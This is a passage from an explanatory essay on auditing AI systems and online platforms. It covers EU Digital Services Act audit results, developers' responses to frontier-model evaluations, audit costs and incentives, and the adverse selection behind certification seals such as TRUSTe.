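AI audits have no common reporting format yet. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats this as a barrier to transparency and proposes a standard "audit card" for an audit's key facts.

### Choosing between the four conclusions

"Met" is the right finding when the auditor has strong evidence that the auditee satisfied the criterion throughout the period. The DSA requires a "reasonable" level of assurance, which the Commission defines as high but not absolute. In the invented report, the auditor recalculated every decision, so it can be confident about the selection rates.

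"Met with reservations" suits the vendor's records because they were complete, but one careless or dishonest employee could leave them incomplete. The reservation describes a weakness that has not yet caused a failure. Auditors should not use it to soften an actual failure, so they need to set the materiality threshold before they see the results. With a 2% allowance for late reviews, they might excuse three late reviews out of 200, but not 46.

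The conclusion covers January to June, so it remains "not met" even though the employer plans to hire more reviewers. If the employer had solved the problem in April, the auditor would still need to report the failure from January to March. The Commission's rules require auditors to document such temporary breaches.

An auditor should report "unable to conclude" when the evidence is missing, whoever is to blame. This finding should not count as a pass, so a certification scheme should withhold the certificate, as it would after a failed audit. Otherwise, a vendor with something to hide would do better to refuse access than to cooperate.

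Combining the separate conclusions into an overall opinion is harder. Under the Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This stops an auditor from hiding a serious failure among dozens of passes, but it also gives a platform with one negative conclusion the same overall opinion as a platform with thirty.

### What the platform audits found

The consulting firm KPMG, which performs some of these audits, compared the published reports in *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

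| | First round, published 2024 | Second round, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* puts the first-round negatives at 18, probably because it includes platforms whose auditors gave no overall opinion.

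The overall opinions look alarming but are not very informative, because failing one obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion. In the second round, only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

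The individual conclusions are more useful. In the second round, platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43% of the reports. In the first round, auditors often blamed failures on missing records, immature procedures or weak internal controls.

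The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may overstate the improvement. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they leave out every obligation on which an auditor reached no conclusion. A platform's figures can therefore improve because its auditor stopped reaching conclusions, as happened with X.

### X changes its auditor

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) describes X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, as an outlier. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it.

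The European Commission was already investigating X over these duties. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes Deloitte, EY and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

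The fear is understandable, but the argument about evidence is weak, because an auditor can always give a conclusion based on the evidence it has and describe what might be missing. If auditors stay silent whenever a regulator is investigating, people lose the audit when they have most reason to want one. Albert adds that investigations and appeals can take years.

According to KPMG, X's second report contained no negative conclusion on any individual obligation. The overall opinion was still negative because of the number of Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram also faced many investigations but received no overall opinion. The differences between the three platforms' overall results therefore mostly reflect their auditors' policies.

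Auditors differed in other ways too. Seventeen of the 19 first-round reports used the assurance standard ISAE 3000, but those on X and Wikipedia did not. In the second round, some auditors explained how they had tested each obligation, while others often left this out. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of any platform, partly because its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG counted it for every obligation in that article.

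Platforms must also assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a "critical impact" before launching it. Under the Commission's rules, auditors should check whether the platform correctly identified such features. Albert found at least three first-round audits that instead recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when to make an assessment. This allowed the auditors to avoid naming a feature that the platform had failed to assess.

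### What a platform must answer, and by when

If a platform's audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report". In this report, the platform must describe what it will do about each recommendation or justify refusing it, and list any alternative measures it has taken. The platform must also send the audit report to the regulators without undue delay and publish it, apart from confidential material, within three months of receiving it.

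X's refusal and its reasons were therefore public. That is an advantage over a private audit, even though X changed little in response. But the platform writes its reply after the auditor has finished. The report that X (2025) published includes a warning that the auditor had not examined X's implementation report. Outsiders may have to wait for the next yearly audit to learn whether a platform kept its promises.

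The third round was still coming out in December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. These guidelines give auditors something more definite to check than a general duty to protect minors. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* expected the audits to also cover a code of conduct on disinformation for the first time, for the platforms that had signed it.

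FTI judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that age verification would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument. Pornhub had kept FTI as its auditor after the first failure, so not every platform switches to a more lenient one, but it still did not change its policy after failing twice.

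Only the regulator, the European Commission, can force a change, and it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information up to January 2026, which had led to 15 investigations. Three of these had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine on X for misleading verification badges and poor advertising transparency. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

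ChatGPT will soon go through the same process. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, as Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports. Under the Commission's timetable, the first audit report is due about a year later, and the public may not see it until early 2028.

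### Do AI developers act on what evaluators find?

Developers have no duty to reply to most outside evaluations of frontier models. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, is the largest study so far of what happens after these evaluations. Harvard's Belfer Center published it on 18 November 2026. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

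The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Casper and colleagues classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They counted a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented the measure and explicitly linked it to the finding.

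Governments did little more. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% may include dangers that companies addressed, because the study would not count a fix made privately, or one made in the next model without crediting the evaluator. Companies may sometimes have good reason to stay silent, since describing a fix can help attackers find a way around it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share without any fix would be 43%, but nobody outside the companies knows the real figure.

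Nevertheless, that ignorance is itself a problem, because customers cannot rely on a repair that nobody has announced and evaluators cannot re-test it. X's refusal to follow FTI's recommendations would also have failed the study's test, but the public could at least read the refusal.

Casper has taken a side in this debate before, as a co-writer of the January 2026 proposal for frontier audits by Brundage and colleagues. The Belfer study ends by recommending formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and finance. Its strict definition of a response helps the case for such rules, though that does not make the count wrong. A recount of the 179 findings by someone with different views, using a looser definition, would be useful.

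### Making repairs happen

An audit contract can impose some of the requirements a law would. It can give each finding its own deadline, for example a week for fixing a flaw that exposes applicants' personal data and three months for updating an outdated manual. A single deadline encourages the auditee to start with whatever is easiest.

The auditor then has to test the repair on new cases. In the invented report, the employer could review the 46 neglected requests without changing anything for later applicants. A better test would use a random sample of requests made after the repair. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 150 of them, all reviewed on time, to be 95% confident that no more than 2% are late. New cases matter even more for an AI model, because a developer can train it to pass the exact tests it failed.

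If the auditee misses a deadline for addressing a serious finding, someone with power over the auditee needs to know. The contract can let the auditor notify a regulator directly, with a short period for the auditee to correct errors of fact. If no regulator is responsible, the notice could go to the auditee's independent directors and then to its customers. An auditor who has to ask permission each time will probably notify fewer people.

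For a certified system, the next step is a warning. ForHumanity's manual distinguishes a certificate that is "at risk" from one the auditor has withdrawn. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, bodies that certify management systems can suspend a certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the company does not solve the problem in that time, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. A middle step is useful because an auditor may hesitate to end a client's certificate over a fault the client could fix in a month. The warning should be public, though, because a buyer who signs a contract during the suspension needs to know about the problem just as much as one who signs after the withdrawal.

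### When a changed model needs a new audit

An AI system may need a new assessment before its certificate expires. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from notified bodies can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for other high-risk systems, but a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial, which allows for systems that keep learning after sale.

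Many AI systems change too often for a full audit each time. For the hiring tool, the contract could sort changes in advance:

- **New audit:** the vendor replaces the underlying model, or the employer starts using the tool for a different purpose, such as choosing whom to dismiss.
- **Repeat the affected tests:** the employer changes the cut-off score, the vendor removes a safeguard or connects the tool to a new source of data, or a very different group of people begins to apply.
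- **Record the change only:** the vendor corrects spelling or rearranges the screen.

The auditee has an interest in calling every change minor, so the auditor should see the complete list of changes and check a random sample of those the auditee classed as too small to test. The auditor can also run a short set of fixed tests every month, which may reveal a change that nobody recorded.

Even if the auditee has changed nothing, a serious incident should reopen the relevant part of the audit, and so should a new method of attack that the original tests did not cover. If a vendor builds on a frontier developer's model, the developer can update that model without telling the vendor. The vendor therefore needs a contract that fixes the model's version or guarantees notice before it changes. Otherwise, it may keep showing customers a valid certificate for a system that has since changed.

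## What firms gain from being audited

Few laws require AI audits, so most companies that buy one expect something in return. On Pondering AI, Ryan Carrier argued that an audit is a business asset because it wins customers, earns public trust, helps a company avoid fines and lawsuits, and gets staff to finish safety work they would otherwise drop when a deadline moved. His charity, ForHumanity, earns money from auditing, so it benefits when companies agree with him.

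### Winning customers

Carrier says that buyers have begun to ask AI vendors whether they reduce bias, protect personal data and can explain what their models do. Some vendors therefore seek an audit before any law requires one. US financial reporting went through a similar voluntary stage. The economist George Benston found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside auditors in 1926, before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required listed companies to file annual reports. Carrier makes the same comparison but wrongly dates the voluntary stage to the early 1970s.

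Something similar happened in business software with SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects its customers' data, using criteria written by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Large buyers usually send a vendor a security questionnaire before signing a contract, and a standard questionnaire for cloud services has 261 questions. Many buyers will accept a SOC 2 report in place of most of the answers. As more buyers came to expect the report, vendors without one began losing sales before buyers had tried their products.

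The audit report can also save work. Suppose a vendor answers 50 questionnaires a year and each takes eight hours. If the report replaces three-quarters of that work, the vendor saves 300 hours a year, even without gaining new customers.

AI certificates are much newer. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, the American accreditation body ANAB first accredited a firm to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, in September 2024. Another option is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering in October 2026 that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems. According to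 Desai, the auditors will retest the agents every quarter.

Nearly everyone who says that buyers want these certificates has something to sell. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, says the standard helps with purchases slowed by custom risk assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance, which lists certified vendors in a public registry, publishes a description of AIUC-1 as "designed to unlock enterprise adoption". Accountants' bodies have made a broader case for their own profession. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with AICPA on how accountants could help close the "trust gap".

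Vendors seem to think a certificate helps them sell. In May 2026, Fieldguide, which makes AI software for accountants, announced that it was the first platform in its category to earn AIUC-1 (Fieldguide, 2026). In November, the finance software company BlackLine said the same about its own category (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first is worth advertising only until a competitor earns the certificate too. After that, every vendor may end up paying for the certificate without being able to charge customers more for it.

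None of these announcements shows that a customer bought a product because of the certificate. More convincing evidence would be the number of AI contracts that require one, or how often a vendor won bids before and after getting it. A vendor can research this on a small scale by asking its ten largest customers which certificate they would accept and which of their questions it would replace.

Vendors may soon have less need for a separate AI certificate, because AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reports that the public can comment until 15 January 2027. KPMG, which sells SOC 2 examinations, expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Buyers might then get enough information about AI from a report that vendors already pay for.

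### What happened after ISO 9000

There is much better evidence about ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards first published in 1987. As with ISO/IEC 42001, auditors certify how a company manages its work, not the product itself.

Certified companies often outperform uncertified ones, but better companies may be more likely to seek certification. Iñaki Heras, Gavin Dick and Martí Casadesús (2002), in *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability*, tested this by comparing 400 certified Spanish companies with 400 uncertified ones. The certified companies did better, but they had already done so before certification, and the study found no improvement afterwards.

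Other researchers tried to compare companies that started out alike. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) matched each certified manufacturer with uncertified ones in the same industry that had been similar in size or profitability. Three years after certification, the certified manufacturers were performing significantly better, whichever comparison group the researchers used. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster.

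Matching can't account for every difference between companies. A company might get certified because it expects a large order from a customer that requires certification, or because an ambitious new manager has arrived. Either could make the company grow faster than its match even if the certificate had no effect.

In *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American factories for 11 years. They found that the factories grew faster after certification, but that better operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about suppliers, which suggests that the certificate helped because it gave buyers information they could not easily check.

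That is encouraging for AI vendors, since few customers can inspect a model. I still expect a smaller benefit at first, because a certificate can reassure only buyers who have heard of it.

### Earning public trust

Most people will never read an audit report, but they might notice a label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, representative by age and gender. Each person rated one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They then learned about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated the same two systems again as if each had earned it.

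On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones. Effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, which the researchers describe as small to medium. On average, people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

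The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Some people may have rated the systems higher the second time because they could tell what the survey was about.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants, a label increased both trust and people's intention to use fictional AI systems. The size of the effect varied a great deal. On a seven-point scale, the same simple label on the same hiring tool raised intention to use it by 1.1 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second. The third experiment used a more detailed label and a representative British sample, and the increase was only about 0.55. A company planning its budget should probably use the smallest of these figures, because the first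 two samples were young and highly educated.

In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. A certified company may therefore benefit partly because people trust its competitors less. But the participants read a statement that the unlabelled system had not received a certificate, and few real vendors would say so in their advertising.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI. Trust increased only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. A seal from an unknown certifier may therefore do little to increase trust, however careful its auditors are.

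Grades can be riskier for a company than a simple pass. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with red, yellow or green labels. People trusted products with better labels more and would pay more for them, but their opinion of the brand did not change. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow-labelled ones. If real customers behave this way, a company gains nothing by publishing a mediocre grade and is better off withholding a bad one.

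It is also unclear how much people care who did the checking. Participants interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company, but *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences between third-party certification and certification by the company itself. People also often misunderstand what a label means. Only two of Scharowski and colleagues' 12 interviewees correctly guessed what the label meant by "fair user interaction".

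All these studies measured what people said about systems they had not used, so the results cannot show whether a label increases sales or keeps customers. In an experiment summarized by OwnYourAI, people did experience how a system performed. When the AI was unreliable, users lost more trust in it if it was certified, because they had expected more.

### Avoiding fines and lawsuits

Carrier's main example is the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024 over its use of people's biometric data. He is certain that obeying the law would have cost less, probably under a tenth as much and perhaps closer to a hundredth. He gives no figures to support that estimate and acknowledges that he does not know how much Meta earned from the practice.

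If he is right about the hundredth, Meta would have spent $14 million on compliance. That would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the $1.4 billion payment by more than one percentage point. Good compliance work could plausibly do that. An audit might not, because the auditor can miss the problem or managers can ignore the report.

Carrier also mentions the $5 billion that Facebook, as Meta was then called, paid over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. This is an awkward example for his argument because Facebook paid the penalty despite having outside assessments of its privacy controls. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required one every two years. PwC did the assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 and found the controls effective, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

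An audit may give a company some help in court, but the law more often rewards good practice than the audit itself. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while following a recognised risk framework. An outside auditor or the company's own staff might find the violation. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some data breach claims if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, which an audit could help prove. California's SB 813, by contrast, treats some audits themselves as relevant evidence.

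An audit can also help people who sue the firm. If the auditor of a hiring tool reports that it rejects too many older applicants and the vendor does nothing for a year, a rejected applicant's lawyer will want that report as evidence that the vendor knew. A company that does not intend to fix what the auditor finds may well be safer in court without an audit, but skipping the audit does not make its applicants any safer.

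### What insurers ask for

Insurers could give companies a more direct reason to get audited, by charging audited companies less or refusing to cover unaudited ones. Miles Brundage, founder of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, predicts that insurers may require them from AI developers and from companies that depend on AI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He also expects pressure from investors, who could sue a listed AI company if it skipped an audit and its shares fell after an accident.

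Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and examines a system before covering it. AIUC sells insurance alongside certification to its standard. Other insurers are moving away from AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A company with such an exclusion may have to buy separate cover, and the insurer that sells it will probably want evidence about the company's AI system.

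In cyber insurance, an audit can protect the policyholder too. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The company agreed to give up the policy. If an outsider had checked the application beforehand, the company could have corrected the answer and fixed its security in time.

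AIUC writes the standard, sells the insurance and has donated to AVERI, which is an unusual mix of interests. A lax standard could lead to more claims, but AIUC may also sell more policies if more companies pass. Its claims record will eventually be better evidence than any description of the standard, particularly if it publishes how often certified systems cause losses.

Catastrophic risks are harder to insure. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for judging these risks, and that licensed verification organisations could provide one. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would create such organisations. Freedman also runs Fathom, another of AVERI's funders. Better audits would help an insurer set a price, but the insurer still could not cover a disaster larger than its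 funds.

### Getting the work finished

The best test of Carrier's claim that an outside check gets work finished comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency chose some high-hazard workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

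Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces than at those not inspected, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. There was no sign that inspection had reduced sales, employment or the companies' chance of survival. Because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, better-run companies could not have volunteered for it, as they can for ISO 9000 certification.

These were government inspectors who could impose fines, so a private auditor whom the company can replace might achieve less. Still, this evidence is stronger than the evidence for Carrier's other three claims. An AI company could cheaply test for the same effect by comparing how many overdue safety tasks its staff complete in the month before an audit with how many they complete in an ordinary month.

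### Why AI companies supported audit laws

OpenAI and Anthropic have backed state laws that require audits. OpenAI called Illinois's SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

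The charitable explanation is that the companies want every developer to meet the same minimum standard. A developer that pays for outside testing and delays a model to fix what the testers find can lose customers to a competitor that does neither. A law that applies to both removes some of that disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic already let evaluators into their offices, so they would be paying for some of this work even without a law.

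The Illinois law gives only limited support to sceptics' suspicion that large companies back rules their smaller competitors cannot afford, because its audit duty starts at $500 million in annual revenue. Even a $600,000 audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.12% of its revenue, compared with 0.003% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The burden is uneven, but it is unlikely to drive anyone out of business. Staff time and delayed releases could cost more than the fee.

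A better argument for the sceptics is that the companies may prefer mild rules to strict ones. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would also have required yearly outside audits but was vetoed by the governor. A first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, or $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

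OpenAI also said that the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework", which would be easier for it to follow than 50 different laws. The companies could have all of these motives at once. A better test of their motives would be whether they support changes that disadvantage them, such as giving regulators an unredacted report or letting someone else choose the auditor.

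### What an audit costs

Reliable audit prices are scarce, and many published ones come from firms that sell audits or audit-preparation software. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 or more. In 2021, before the EU's AI Act became law, the European Commission and its contractors, the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, estimated audit costs for ordinary high-risk systems.

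| What a company pays for | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Making one high-risk system that costs about €170,000 meet the EU's requirements | €6,000–€7,000 | European Commission |
| Verifying that the system meets them | €3,000–€7,500 | European Commission |
| Building a quality management system from nothing | €193,000–€330,000, then about €71,400 a year | CEPS, ICF and Wavestone |

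These costs are forecasts, but they suggest that the audit itself may cost less than the record-keeping it requires. A company that already keeps good records pays mainly to have them checked, while a company without records has to create them first.

This cost is hard on small firms. Suppose a vendor of hiring software has €1 million in yearly sales and no quality management system. Building one would cost at least 19% of a year's sales. If the vendor keeps 25 cents of each additional euro of sales, it would then need about €286,000 in extra sales every year to cover the upkeep. A vendor a thousand times larger could pay for the most expensive version with 0.03% of its yearly sales.

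Audits also take more time per employee at small companies. For ISO 9001, the certifiable standard in the ISO 9000 family, international guidance starts from about two days of auditing for a company with ten employees and 13 days for one with a thousand. The smaller company's starting figure is about 15 times as high per employee. The company's own staff will spend longer than this preparing documents and answering questions, but few companies publish how long.

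Desai warns that the market will have gaps if assessments are too expensive for smaller firms, and she wants requirements to match the risk. This is partly against the interest of her own firm, which would gain from charging more for assessments. A small vendor can keep the cost down by having one product audited instead of the whole company, and by asking several customers to agree on the same criteria before it hires an auditor. If the only customer asking for a certificate is worth €20,000 a year, the vendor may do better to answer the questionnaire instead.

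## When a certificate is informative and when it is empty

A vendor of hiring software buys a certificate to convince customers that it is careful. The certificate is good evidence of this only if careless vendors usually fail the audit or never apply.

### Who applies for a certificate

Suppose an audit costs a firm F, including preparation, and a certificate brings the firm V in extra profit. If a careless firm passes with probability p, applying brings it p × V on average, so it applies when p × V is greater than F.

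With F at $100,000 and V at $300,000, a careless firm stays away only if its chance of passing is below one third. If more customers start asking for the certificate and V rises to $1 million, that chance must be below 10%. The more a certificate is worth, the stricter the audit must be to keep careless firms out. An audit that keeps them out in its first year may attract them five years later, even if the auditors are just as strict.

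The buyer sees only which firms have a certificate. Suppose 100 firms apply, half of them careful, and careful firms pass 90% of the time. If careless firms pass 60% of the time, 45 careful firms and 30 careless ones get certificates, so 60% of certified firms are careful, only slightly more than the 50% the buyer would have assumed without an audit. If careless firms pass only 10% of the time, five of them get certificates, and 90% of certified firms are careful.

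Much of the benefit of a strict audit comes from discouraging careless firms from applying, which could further raise the share of certified firms that are careful. If a careless firm has a 10% chance of passing and an audit costs $100,000, it can expect to gain by applying only if the certificate is worth more than $1 million. If the certificate is worth less, careless firms have no reason to apply, and nearly all certified firms are careful.

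A certificate can also be evidence that its holder is less trustworthy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives from Bayes' rule that a certificate should raise a buyer's trust only if trustworthy firms hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. That depends on who applies as well as who passes. Suppose there are 100 careful firms and 100 careless ones. Most of the careful firms already have loyal customers, so only 20 apply, and 18 pass. Of the careless firms, 50 apply and 30 pass. Then 18 of the 48 certified firms are careful, or about 38%, compared with 54% of the uncertified ones. Careless firms apply more often, which economists call adverse selection, so a buyer would do better to choose an uncertified firm even though the auditor passes careful applicants at a higher rate.

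### What the model leaves out

**Repeated audits.** If nobody publishes failures, a firm can keep trying until it passes. A careless firm with a 10% chance of passing each audit has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. If all the applicants in the earlier example may try three times, the share of certified firms that are careful falls from 90% to about 79%. In practice, the attempts won't be fully independent. A second auditor may well find the same fault as the first, but a firm can also learn what the auditor looks for, which can improve its chances on later attempts.

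A careless firm that gets certified can lose more from the damage to its reputation if it is exposed than the certificate was worth. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and a certificate is worth $1 million, but a careless firm that gets one has a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost it $2 million. That risk reduces the certificate's average value to $600,000, so the firm won't apply if its chance of passing is below one in six, instead of one in ten. Auditors can lose their reputations too, but only if buyers find out which auditors passed the careless firms.

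Some firms become careful in order to pass an audit. If a certificate is worth $1 million and becoming careful raises a firm's chance of passing from 10% to 90%, the firm gains $800,000 on average and would spend up to that much on improving. If careless firms already pass 60% of the time, improving is worth only $300,000. A lenient audit therefore still gives firms a reason to make cheap repairs, but much less reason to make expensive ones.

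### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and payment pages. Microsoft and eBay both had one. Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, wanted to know whether the certified sites were safer.

He took about half a million of the most popular websites, according to a large American internet provider, and checked them against TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list. To judge the sites, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically, entered a new email address into each form it found, and counted the junk mail that arrived. The software also installed each program a site offered, using a separate virtual computer for each one, and scanned for spyware.

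| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. One of them belonged to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software blocked attempts to remove it and disguised itself as a printer driver. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

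Edelman blames weak standards and enforcement. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and some of its rules repeated what the law or credit card companies already required. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. After 3,416 complaints since January 2003, it had not required any member to change anything. Members also paid TRUSTe fees of up to $7,999 a year. At that price, a site that expected to gain $50,000 a year from the seal would apply if it had more than a 16% chance of getting it.

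The seal seems to have become less informative over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The 5.4% figure covers only members among the popular sites. Edelman had no records of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He argues that the seal survived because some users learn slowly or never learn, so the good reputation of the first members makes the seal worth buying for later, worse ones.

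There are two reasons to be cautious about Edelman's finding. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. SiteAdvisor also tested for things TRUSTe did not certify. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that ordinary users take a seal as a general sign of good behaviour. That is a fair criticism of how the seal worked in practice, but it doesn't prove that TRUSTe applied its own rules badly.

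TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion and called its processes rigorous. It wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a buyer needs to know how often careless applicants failed, and the overall failure rate doesn't show that. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 yearly reviews of certified companies between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

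Edelman found better results for a rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites this could easily be luck. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate for the BBBOnLine seal was even worse than for TRUSTe's, but it was not statistically significant. The closer checks also created a backlog, and the programme closed to new applicants. A strict certifier can lose business to a lenient one if customers can't tell their seals apart.

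### The allegations against Delve

A more recent dispute concerns SOC 2, the accountants' report on data protection. Delve sells software that is supposed to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits quickly. MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

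In March 2026, an anonymous former client accused Delve of writing auditors' conclusions for them and giving clients fake evidence. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) relied on hundreds of client reports accessible through a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software.

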